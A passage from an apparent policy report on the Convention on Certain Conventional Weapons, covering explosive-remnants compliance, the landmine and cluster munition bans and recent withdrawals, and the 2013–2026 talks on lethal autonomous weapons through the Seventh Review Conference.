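According to the United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts* (2025), 99 of the CCW's 128 parties have accepted the protocol. Every party is supposed to report each year on what it has done, and on average about 60 per cent do. Seventeen states have never missed a year, and 24 have never sent a report.

There is little evidence on record-keeping. Several delegations at the 2025 meeting described national practices such as systematically registering the ammunition their forces use. The report on the meeting contains no example of a government giving its strike records to a former enemy, though that exchange would help clearance teams most.

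Landmines and explosive remnants killed at least 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, according to UN figures published by YubaNet. Of the eight countries with the highest casualty rates, Afghanistan, Ukraine, Mali and Burkina Faso have accepted Protocol V, while Myanmar, Syria, Nigeria and Yemen have not. Of the four parties, only Ukraine is on the list of states that had reported by the November 2025 conference.

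The war in Ukraine is the most important test, because both Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The duty to record munitions applies during the fighting, but the duties to clear them and to help the other side begin only after it ends. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*, 46 states expressed deep concern in 2024 about reports that Russia had failed to comply with its CCW obligations, though their complaint concerned the convention in general. Israel has not accepted the protocol, so the protocol does not require it to help with clearance after its operations in Gaza and Lebanon. Lebanon has not joined either.

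The parties' own meetings have also had problems. In November 2025 the parties could not reach consensus on the agenda or the rules of procedure, so they did not consider the experts' report. They did approve a final document and plans for the following year.

Clearance has continued in many countries, but it is hard to credit to Protocol V. Laos had been removing bombs for decades before it joined. Norwegian People's Aid's *Global clearance of cluster munition remnants reaches record high* (2025) reports that 84.55 square kilometres were cleared in 2024 by parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a separate treaty that sets each party a clearance deadline. The ICRC's *Power of humanity* (2022) described duties on clearance and victim assistance as "progressively being met", but it was assessing that treaty, the mine ban and Protocol V together. Many of the same governments belong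 to all three, and the same organisations and donors often carry out and fund the work. Protocol V did create annual reports and expert meetings, but nobody has shown how much land was cleared or how many lives were saved because of it.

### Regulating consequences instead of weapons

Protocol V leaves a technology legal and assigns responsibility for the damage it causes. One advantage of this approach is that the rules go out of date slowly. The definition covers any conventional munition containing explosives, apart from mines and similar devices, so it applies without amendment to an unexploded grenade dropped from a drone.

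The clearance requirement is also meant to influence behaviour before a war. United Nations minutes from November 2006 refer to the "polluter-pays principle", and Maresca expected the cost of clearance to encourage governments to buy more reliable munitions. However, a government will spend money on better fuses only if it expects to pay for clearing the duds, and the words "where feasible" make that cost easy to avoid.

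Nunn, a legal consultant, recommends a similar approach to autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026). Even if states cannot agree on a ban, she argues, they could agree to keep logs, share information and investigate civilian harm. She also points out that a minefield can be mapped and cleared, whereas targeting software spreads through military doctrine and supply chains and leaves nothing physical to remove. An agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore have to rely more on record-keeping, which is the part of Protocol V with the least evidence behind it.

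Rules about a weapon's aftermath also come too late for people hurt or killed in the attack itself. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) cites 1,063 recorded casualties from cluster munitions in 2025, 946 from attacks and 117 from remnants. Even perfect compliance with Protocol V would have prevented only some of the 117. Reducing the number of casualties from attacks required limits on the weapon itself, which the CCW's parties later tried and failed to agree on.

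## Landmines and cluster munitions: when states left the forum

Protocol V allowed armies to use cluster munitions, and the CCW's mine protocol had already allowed anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Governments that wanted to ban these weapons gave up on the CCW both times and negotiated separate treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. States negotiated both quickly, and most countries have joined them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

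### The mine protocol of 1996

The CCW's original Protocol II of 1980 did not apply to civil wars, although mines did much of their damage in civil wars such as those in Angola and Cambodia. The parties adopted an amended version on 3 May 1996, and it entered into force on 3 December 1998. It extended the rules to internal conflicts and banned anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. Each mine must give off a signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron.

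The amended protocol also limited how long some mines stay dangerous. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, at least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Armies may still lay long-lived mines by hand, but only inside a marked, monitored area with a fence or similar barrier. Governments could postpone the detectability and self-destruction rules for up to nine years.

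Many governments and campaigners had wanted a complete ban. The compromise relied on soldiers to maintain fences in wartime and on mines to self-destruct, but a civilian who finds a mine cannot tell whether its self-destruct device has worked. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) quotes a description of the protocol as "overly complex and insufficiently stringent" for the crisis, and cites an author who blamed the practice of deciding by consensus.

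### The Ottawa process

Five months later, from 3 to 5 October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for states that favoured a ban. Only governments that endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations could take part fully. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 50 participating states and 24 observers. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone back to sign a finished treaty by the end of 1997, though no international body had given him a mandate to do so.

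Between February and June 1997, governments worked on the text in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. A core group that included Austria, Norway, South Africa and Mexico led the process with Canada. To participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo in September, states had to sign another declaration committing them to finish that year. States that refused could attend only as observers, without a role in decisions. The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to change the text, so no single participant had a veto.

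The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental groups, called for a ban before most governments did. Its members, including mine survivors and military veterans, took part throughout the talks. One American negotiator complained that campaigners had "virtually equal status" with diplomats. In Oslo the United States asked for a geographic exception, changes to the definition and a right to make reservations. The campaign lobbied against these requests and they failed.

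The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997, and more than 120 states signed it in Ottawa that December. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification. It forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and gives them four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. It defines these mines as ones set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, so the ban covers homemade mines and models designed after 1997. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier detonates by command.

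### Anti-vehicle mines and the conference of 2006

The CCW remained the obvious place to deal with anti-vehicle mines. In 2001 the United States and Denmark proposed a protocol that would have required all of these mines to be detectable and those scattered from a distance to self-destruct or deactivate. Supporters argued that anti-vehicle mines block roads to aid convoys and returning refugees for years after a war. The proposal let armies keep the weapon, and about thirty states came to support it.

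Russia, China and Pakistan were among the states that resisted a new protocol. They objected to the cost of replacing or altering their stocks, and saw military value in hard-to-detect mines. Some also thought the 1996 protocol was sufficient. After five years of talks, the Third Review Conference ended in November 2006 without a protocol. Twenty-five states, including the United States, instead declared that they would follow similar limits as national policy. The declaration was not legally binding, and the main opponents did not join it.

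This failure complicates the usual account of the CCW, in which great powers block humanitarian rules that smaller states want. The United States was the main sponsor of the proposed rule, which was modest. But the rule would have made other large armies spend money and give up a military advantage, as would the submunitions proposals in the Protocol V talks.

The same conference refused to open negotiations on cluster munitions. Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon a few months earlier. A group of states had proposed a specific protocol before the meeting began, but several others opposed it. On the last day, Norway announced that it would start a separate process.

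### The Oslo process

Norway copied much of the Ottawa method. In February 2007, 46 states in Oslo endorsed a declaration that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a ban. Conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington followed. To negotiate the final text in Dublin, states first had to endorse a declaration from the Wellington meeting that committed them to work from an existing draft.

The core group, which again included Austria, Ireland and Mexico, wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. It avoided the common UN practice of printing every delegation's preferred wording in brackets, which can leave diplomats arguing over hundreds of alternatives. Norway paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. Campaigners could speak in the negotiations but could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty.

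On 30 May 2008 the 107 participating states adopted the convention in Dublin by acclamation. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, after thirty ratifications and the same six-month wait. According to a background sheet from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), the ban applies to munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, though they can ask for more time to clear it.

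The states that chose to take part still disagreed on some points. Some wanted to keep advanced weapons, so the convention's definition of cluster munitions excludes those with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. NATO members also worried about fighting beside the United States, so Article 21 lets a party's forces join operations with a state that uses cluster munitions. The party still must not use them itself, or expressly request their use when it controls the choice of munitions.

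The Dublin negotiations, like those in Oslo in 1997, had a two-thirds voting rule that delegates never used. Human Rights Watch still lists voting among the main reasons for success, along with a common purpose, deadlines and broad participation. It has a stake in that conclusion, since it campaigned for both treaties and wants states to take autonomous weapons to another forum too. But even an unused voting rule can change negotiations, because an isolated government has more reason to compromise if the others can outvote it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is more direct evidence that voting rules matter, because one state voted against it and one abstained, and under consensus the single vote against would have prevented adoption. For mines and cluster munitions, though, the entry conditions probably mattered more, because they kept out governments that opposed a ban before anyone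 needed to outvote them.

### The rival cluster munitions protocol

Norway's initiative also revived the CCW talks. The United States had opposed new rules in 2006, but in June 2007 it said it would support negotiations within the CCW, and in November the parties agreed to start work on a proposal. They kept negotiating after states adopted the Dublin treaty because the largest holders of cluster munitions had not joined it.

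The draft that reached the Fourth Review Conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. States could have kept newer ones that had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device, or that left no more than one per cent of their submunitions unexploded. They could have continued using other newer types for up to twelve years.

The United States led the states that supported a protocol, and Russia, China, India and Israel were also prepared to accept one. The Americans argued that states outside the Dublin treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's cluster munitions, and that partial limits on those stocks would help civilians more than a total ban that those states ignored. They said the protocol would immediately prohibit about two million American cluster munitions.

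Opponents answered that the oldest munitions were nearing the end of their useful life anyway. They also feared that the protocol would give legal cover to the newer ones, whose safeguards often fail in combat. The ICRC warned that states would be adopting, for the first time, a humanitarian rule weaker than one already in force. On the last day of the conference, fifty states said they could not accept the text, and the talks ended without a protocol.

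In this case the smaller states and campaigners benefited from the consensus practice they had criticised. Whether they were right to use it depends on what the large military powers would otherwise have done. The protocol's opponents hoped that the stigma of a complete ban would eventually bring in more states. Fifteen years later the United States, Russia and China are still outside the Dublin treaty, so the stigma has not brought in the states that mattered most. The rejected protocol might have removed many old weapons, but it probably would not have prevented the use of cluster munitions in Ukraine, because it allowed newer models with a self-destruct device.

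### How long each attempt took

| Agreement | First formal proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | Proposal to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended mine protocol (CCW) | February 1993 | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 3 years 3 months | 2 years 7 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 11 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Autumn 2006 | 30 May 2008 | 1 August 2010 | about 1 year 7 months | 2 years 2 months |
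| Anti-vehicle mine protocol (CCW) | 2001 | Abandoned in 2006 | None | None | None |
| Cluster munitions protocol (CCW) | Autumn 2006 | Rejected in November 2011 | None | None | None |

Axworthy's invitation counts as the first proposal for the Mine Ban Treaty because the governments present could negotiate the treaty themselves. The short times for the two bans leave out much of the earlier work. Diplomats had already spent three years on mines in the CCW, and the Mine Ban Treaty was adopted about 4 years and 7 months after France requested a review conference in February 1993. Switzerland had asked the CCW for binding rules on submunitions in December 2000, about seven and a half years before the Dublin conference. Leaving the CCW saved time once enough governments wanted a ban, but the failed talks there had helped to persuade them.

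### What the bans achieved

The Mine Ban Treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigns' joint research project, counts 94 parties that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists Greece and Ukraine as the two parties that missed their deadlines and still have stocks. Clearance has been slower. In 2014 the parties set a goal of clearing all their mined land by 2025, but only five finished in that period.

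The cluster munitions treaty has 112 parties. Of these, 42 had declared stocks and have destroyed them all, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008, though cluster munitions were used in May 2026 in the north of Mali, a party to the treaty.

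Destruction on this scale is hard to explain without the treaties. Some of the weapons were old and would have been scrapped eventually, but the treaties set deadlines and required public reports. These requirements did not bind states that stayed out. Half of the 6,929 people recorded as killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

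Supporters argue that the bans also restrained non-members by making the weapons shameful. Their best example is the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that until 2024 the United States transferred no anti-personnel mines of the banned kind, made no new ones, and had used them only once since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. But its moratorium on exports began in 1992, before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that part of its restraint.

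Much of this restraint has since disappeared. The United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that lets commanders use them without geographic limits. The United States also loosened its policy on cluster munitions. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised that from 2019 it would use only types that left no more than one per cent of submunitions unexploded. It dropped that deadline in 2017. In December 2025 the United States and Russia cast the only votes against the UN's annual resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty, which the United States had never voted against before.

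Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, and Ukraine has also used cluster munitions. From mid-2025 to mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand used cluster munitions too, and researchers found evidence of new production in nine countries, none of which are parties to the treaty banning them. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey, partly through a Bulgarian company. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids helping with transfers, so the plan would test whether parties enforce it against their own firms.

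The stigma therefore influenced some non-members, but only while they felt safe enough to do without the weapons. A state outside a treaty can reverse its policy with one order, without having to notify other governments or explain its decision to them.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025. Its government argued that Russia used these weapons freely and that Lithuania should have every lawful means of defence. It also pointed out that neighbouring allies, including Latvia and Poland, had never accepted the ban.

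Five states then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) lists the dates they filed their notices, and each notice took effect six months later.

| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five states cited the threat from Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said their countries "can use every necessary measure to defend our territory and freedom". The military argument draws on the war in Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian defence institute. The Baltic states plan to lay anti-personnel mines along their eastern borders only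 if fighting begins. Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to manufacture the mines.

The timing had a legal reason. Under Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty, a state that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over, so Ukraine cannot leave while it is fighting Russia. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. The other parties rejected this in December, saying that the treaty does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers also doubt the argument, since the treaty exists to restrain armies in wartime. Article 20 was written to hold states to the ban during a war, but it also gave Russia's other neighbours, who feared an attack, a reason to leave early, because they could see that they would be unable to leave once a war had started.

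Critics reply that mines mostly hurt civilians, who made up about 84 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2025. Modern mines can self-destruct, but some fail to do so. INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* called mines a weapon "of limited military utility" and warned that leaving the treaty would endanger humanitarian law more widely. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, linked the mine withdrawals to Lithuania's earlier exit. In a press release from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), she told governments to be "extremely wary of a wider domino effect".

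The critics have strong evidence about harm to civilians, but their claim that the mines have little military value is less convincing after 2023, when Russian minefields covered by artillery and drones slowed Ukraine's attack. However, Russia combined anti-personnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty permits, so the Ukrainian case does not show how much anti-personnel mines would add to a defence built around legal mines.

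The evidence for a domino effect is mixed. Lithuania left both treaties, and four governments jointly announced plans to leave the mine ban. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined the mine ban during the same period. No sixth state had left the mine ban by early December 2026. All the states that left are on or near the border of Russia, a large military power that had never accepted the ban. Russia's absence made the treaty easier to negotiate in 1997, but it also meant that Russia's neighbours gave up a weapon that Russia kept.

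## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks

The CCW's parties decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and they still have not agreed to negotiate rules on them. In September 2026 an expert group adopted by consensus a description of these weapons and a list of non-binding "elements". Two months later the Seventh Review Conference told the group to write a full document by 2028, but did not decide whether the document would be binding.

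### From informal talks to a drafting mandate

Diplomats held informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all parties, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. The group first met in November 2017.

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a binding instrument. This report treats that as the first formal proposal because it was a written request for a negotiating mandate, but some governments had called for a ban earlier, so the starting date is open to argument. More than eight years later there is no adopted treaty text.

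In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Because the principles added no new duties, states opposed to a treaty could accept them. In December 2021 many governments wanted the Sixth Review Conference to open negotiations, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, had misgivings. The conference only extended the talks, and the group met for ten days in 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

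In November 2023, the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase allowed supporters of a treaty and supporters of voluntary guidelines to work on the same text. This was also the group's first three-year mandate (Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The parties asked for a result by the end of 2025 if possible, but the group needed all three years.

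Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years, along with many informal consultations. The experts who prepared Protocol V met for five weeks in 2002 alone.

Support for using the text as a basis for negotiations grew quickly in the last year. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the research arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, records 42 states behind a joint statement in September 2025 and 76 in total a year later. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The count includes states that were ready to negotiate an instrument but had not explicitly asked for a binding one.

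### The two-tier approach

Many proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit certain autonomous weapons, and the second would allow the others but limit how armies use them.

Governments disagree about what belongs in the first tier. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed to outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC also wants to prohibit weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people. In a paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting the remaining systems to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only if fighters use it, and that use is harder for software to recognise.

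A ban limited to weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law would change little, because using them is already illegal. It would mainly give designers and buyers a clear warning. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change the law considerably, because armies may lawfully attack enemy soldiers and no existing treaty requires a person to choose each one.

### How the September 2026 report describes the weapon

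The group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any delegation could reopen a paragraph until the last evening, and several did. The successive drafts, the chair's explanations and governments' statements show how the text changed before the group adopted it on 4 September.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technical components that work together as a single system. The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target with no human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the parameters for its targets, or if it damages objects without killing anyone.

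The adopted report keeps this approach in paragraph 25. However, it excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific targets and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news account of the report and the November conference.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch told delegates that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exclude a system from the category by arguing that it built the system mainly for something else. The blinding laser protocol, by contrast, applies to weapons based on what their makers designed them to do.

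He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have chosen the group themselves and the exception applies. If they give the weapon a category, such as a type of vehicle, and the weapon identifies which objects fit, it counts as autonomous. The distinction is fairly clear on paper, but applying it depends largely on how precisely the officers identified the formation, and an outsider would need the attacker's records to check that.

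### Human judgement and control

Much of the argument in 2025 was about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It was a compromise between "meaningful human control", which the ICRC and many campaigners prefer, and "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording in American policy. "Context-appropriate" meant that the degree of control could vary, so a ship's defence against incoming missiles might need less supervision than a drone searching a town.

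In the December draft, states were to ensure this control by several means:

- A responsible chain of command would operate the weapon, and a person would assess the legal obligations.
- Commanders would limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
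- Users would be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it would destroy or disable itself.

The adopted report keeps the chain of command and the limits on scale, targets, time and area. According to 日本時事新聞, it calls for a means of deactivation only as far as feasible. On the last day, Türkiye referred to the words "control and human judgment" appearing throughout the text, which suggests that the main phrase has also lost its qualifier.

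The meaning of that phrase is still unsettled. Türkiye stated for the record that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting. If each government decides what control requires, the phrase will restrain only governments that already take human control seriously.

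### Prohibitions, safeguards and deletions

The December draft contained four prohibitions. The first covered weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Another prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A third prohibited attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under the fourth, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that could not be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

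In den Bosch removed the fourth on 3 September, the day before the deadline. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it was treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He suggested the subject could return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it. Armenia would also have liked the text to cover transfers and the risk of weapons reaching other users.

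In August the ICRC (2026) urged delegates to keep all four prohibitions, including the one on unpredictable effects. It told the November conference that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was missing from the final report. In its view, the group could not agree on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
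|---|---|---|
| What counts as autonomous | Able to identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention | Similar, except where people choose the specific targets and timing |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Use prohibited | No specific ban, according to the ICRC |
| Making or transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed |
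| Deactivation | States should ensure it | As far as feasible |
| Targeting people | No specific ban | No specific ban |

More of the practical safeguards survived. States are to review the legality of new weapons, guard against bias in data and AI models, and counter automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. The measures In den Bosch listed cover every stage of a weapon's life and are based on the requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects. This is slightly weaker than the earlier wording, which would have required states to ensure that people do understand them. Responsibility cannot pass from people to a machine.

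None of this is legally binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create legal obligations nor provide a basis for a treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, leaving the result well below its expectations. It still called the common understanding "no minor feat", which seems fair. States that disagree about a treaty now share a description of the weapon, which they lacked for most of the talks, though they agreed partly because the text required so little of them.

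### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Observers include states outside the convention, international organisations such as the ICRC, and campaign groups.

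The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. They also failed to agree on the opening part of a final declaration. The final document records these failures without naming the states responsible. Reaching Critical Will reported that the CCW's annual meeting in 2025 had already been cut from three days to one, and lasted 31 minutes. Procedural disputes had thus begun to affect the whole convention, including the parts unrelated to autonomous weapons.

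Delegates did manage to decide on the expert group's future. Governments had submitted very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the outcome:

| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
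| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Document whose legal nature is undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Under the final document, the group must write, by consensus, a text on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. The group must also consider whether the law needs to be codified and developed. Its report will recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

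The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will report on progress to the parties on 10–12 November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also added one full-time post to the convention's small support staff.

The new mandate goes further than the old one by requiring the group to produce a document, not just its elements. It also gives supporters of a treaty a deadline. Opponents gave up very little, because any party can still prevent the group from recommending a protocol in 2028, and the parties would then have to agree on one themselves.

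### What the main governments wanted

In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document because states could apply it immediately, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. The United States also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

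Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that there was no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions", and called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. In November it would not accept the word "negotiate" in the decision. China's position was less definite. It supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

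Britain and France emphasised preserving the consensus. At the September preparatory meeting, Britain asked for a mandate that built on the group's results and could win broad support. A few days earlier, France had reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty, but said the text contained enough for a future instrument. Germany and France had both backed a two-tier framework since at least 2022. Peru's ambassador chaired the conference committee on new protocols and autonomous weapons, and promised to run it impartially.

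The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, asked the parties to pursue a binding instrument urgently. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument at some time since it began monitoring, and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the drafts that preceded the September report. The opponents are a minority by any of these measures, but the parties decide by consensus.

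Switzerland defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose new rules make the serious legal argument that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. Armies must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians. A commander who breaks these rules with an autonomous weapon is as responsible as one who breaks them with artillery. A weapon that recognises its target more reliably than a frightened soldier might also save lives, and a hurried treaty could prohibit it along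 with more dangerous systems.

Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules assume that a person judges a particular attack. An officer who fires a missile at a chosen building can estimate who is inside, but one who sends out a weapon to search an area for several hours does not know where it will strike or who will be nearby. Existing law prohibits excessive harm but does not specify how long such a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or how much its users must understand about it. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. The ICRC added in November that AI had shown the potential to act beyond the control of its developers and users.

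The opponents are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but the CCW's history suggests that specific rules can still be useful. In 1991, lawyers disagreed about whether the general ban on unnecessary suffering covered blinding lasers. A protocol later settled the question for the states that accepted it.

The second disagreement is about timing. The American paper is correct that a treaty is hard to revise. Diplomats writing a rule in 2015 would probably not have anticipated how armies use AI today. But a voluntary commitment is also easier to abandon. In 2017, the United States dropped its own deadline for giving up unreliable cluster munitions.

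The American timetable also weakens the claim that voluntary rules would arrive sooner. The laser protocol, the amended mine protocol and Protocol V each entered into force between 2 years 7 months and 2 years 11 months after adoption. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2027 under the seven-state plan might have become binding in the second half of 2030, about a year after the first version of the American document, which was due by the end of 2029. However, the seven-state schedule was optimistic, and states could have started to apply the American document at once.

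Waiting also makes a prohibition harder to achieve. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that technology would overtake the talks if states delayed. Once armies have bought autonomous weapons, trained with them and built plans around them, a prohibition becomes more expensive to carry out, and governments with large stocks have a reason to define existing systems as acceptable. Similarly, China, Russia and Pakistan objected to the cost of changing submunitions they already owned. The United States dropped its blinding laser before full production, but armies already use weapons with autonomous functions, so a prohibition has probably already become somewhat harder to achieve.

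### Whether a definition must come first

For years, some governments argued that they could not negotiate rules for a weapon they had not defined. The argument has some merit, because a government cannot judge how a rule would affect it without knowing which of its weapons the rule would cover. Depending on the definition, a ban on "autonomous weapons" might cover missile defences that ships have carried for decades, or only machines that nobody has built.

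Others replied that negotiators can settle the definition and the rules together. States will accept a broad definition much more readily if it triggers only testing and training requirements than if it triggers a ban. The delegates who wrote the blinding laser protocol argued about the meaning of permanent blindness while they negotiated the prohibition.

The September report at least partly supports the second view. States agreed on what In den Bosch called a "working characterization" without deciding what kind of instrument it would belong to. The paragraph is without prejudice to future understandings, so delegations can reopen it, and probably will if the text becomes a treaty. Proposals to define the weapon by its purpose or primary function are likely to return, because a narrower definition would exempt more existing weapons. Still, a government can no longer plausibly say that talks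 on a protocol must wait until states have some common idea of the subject.

### The General Assembly route

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so Russia and the United States cannot block them. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025.

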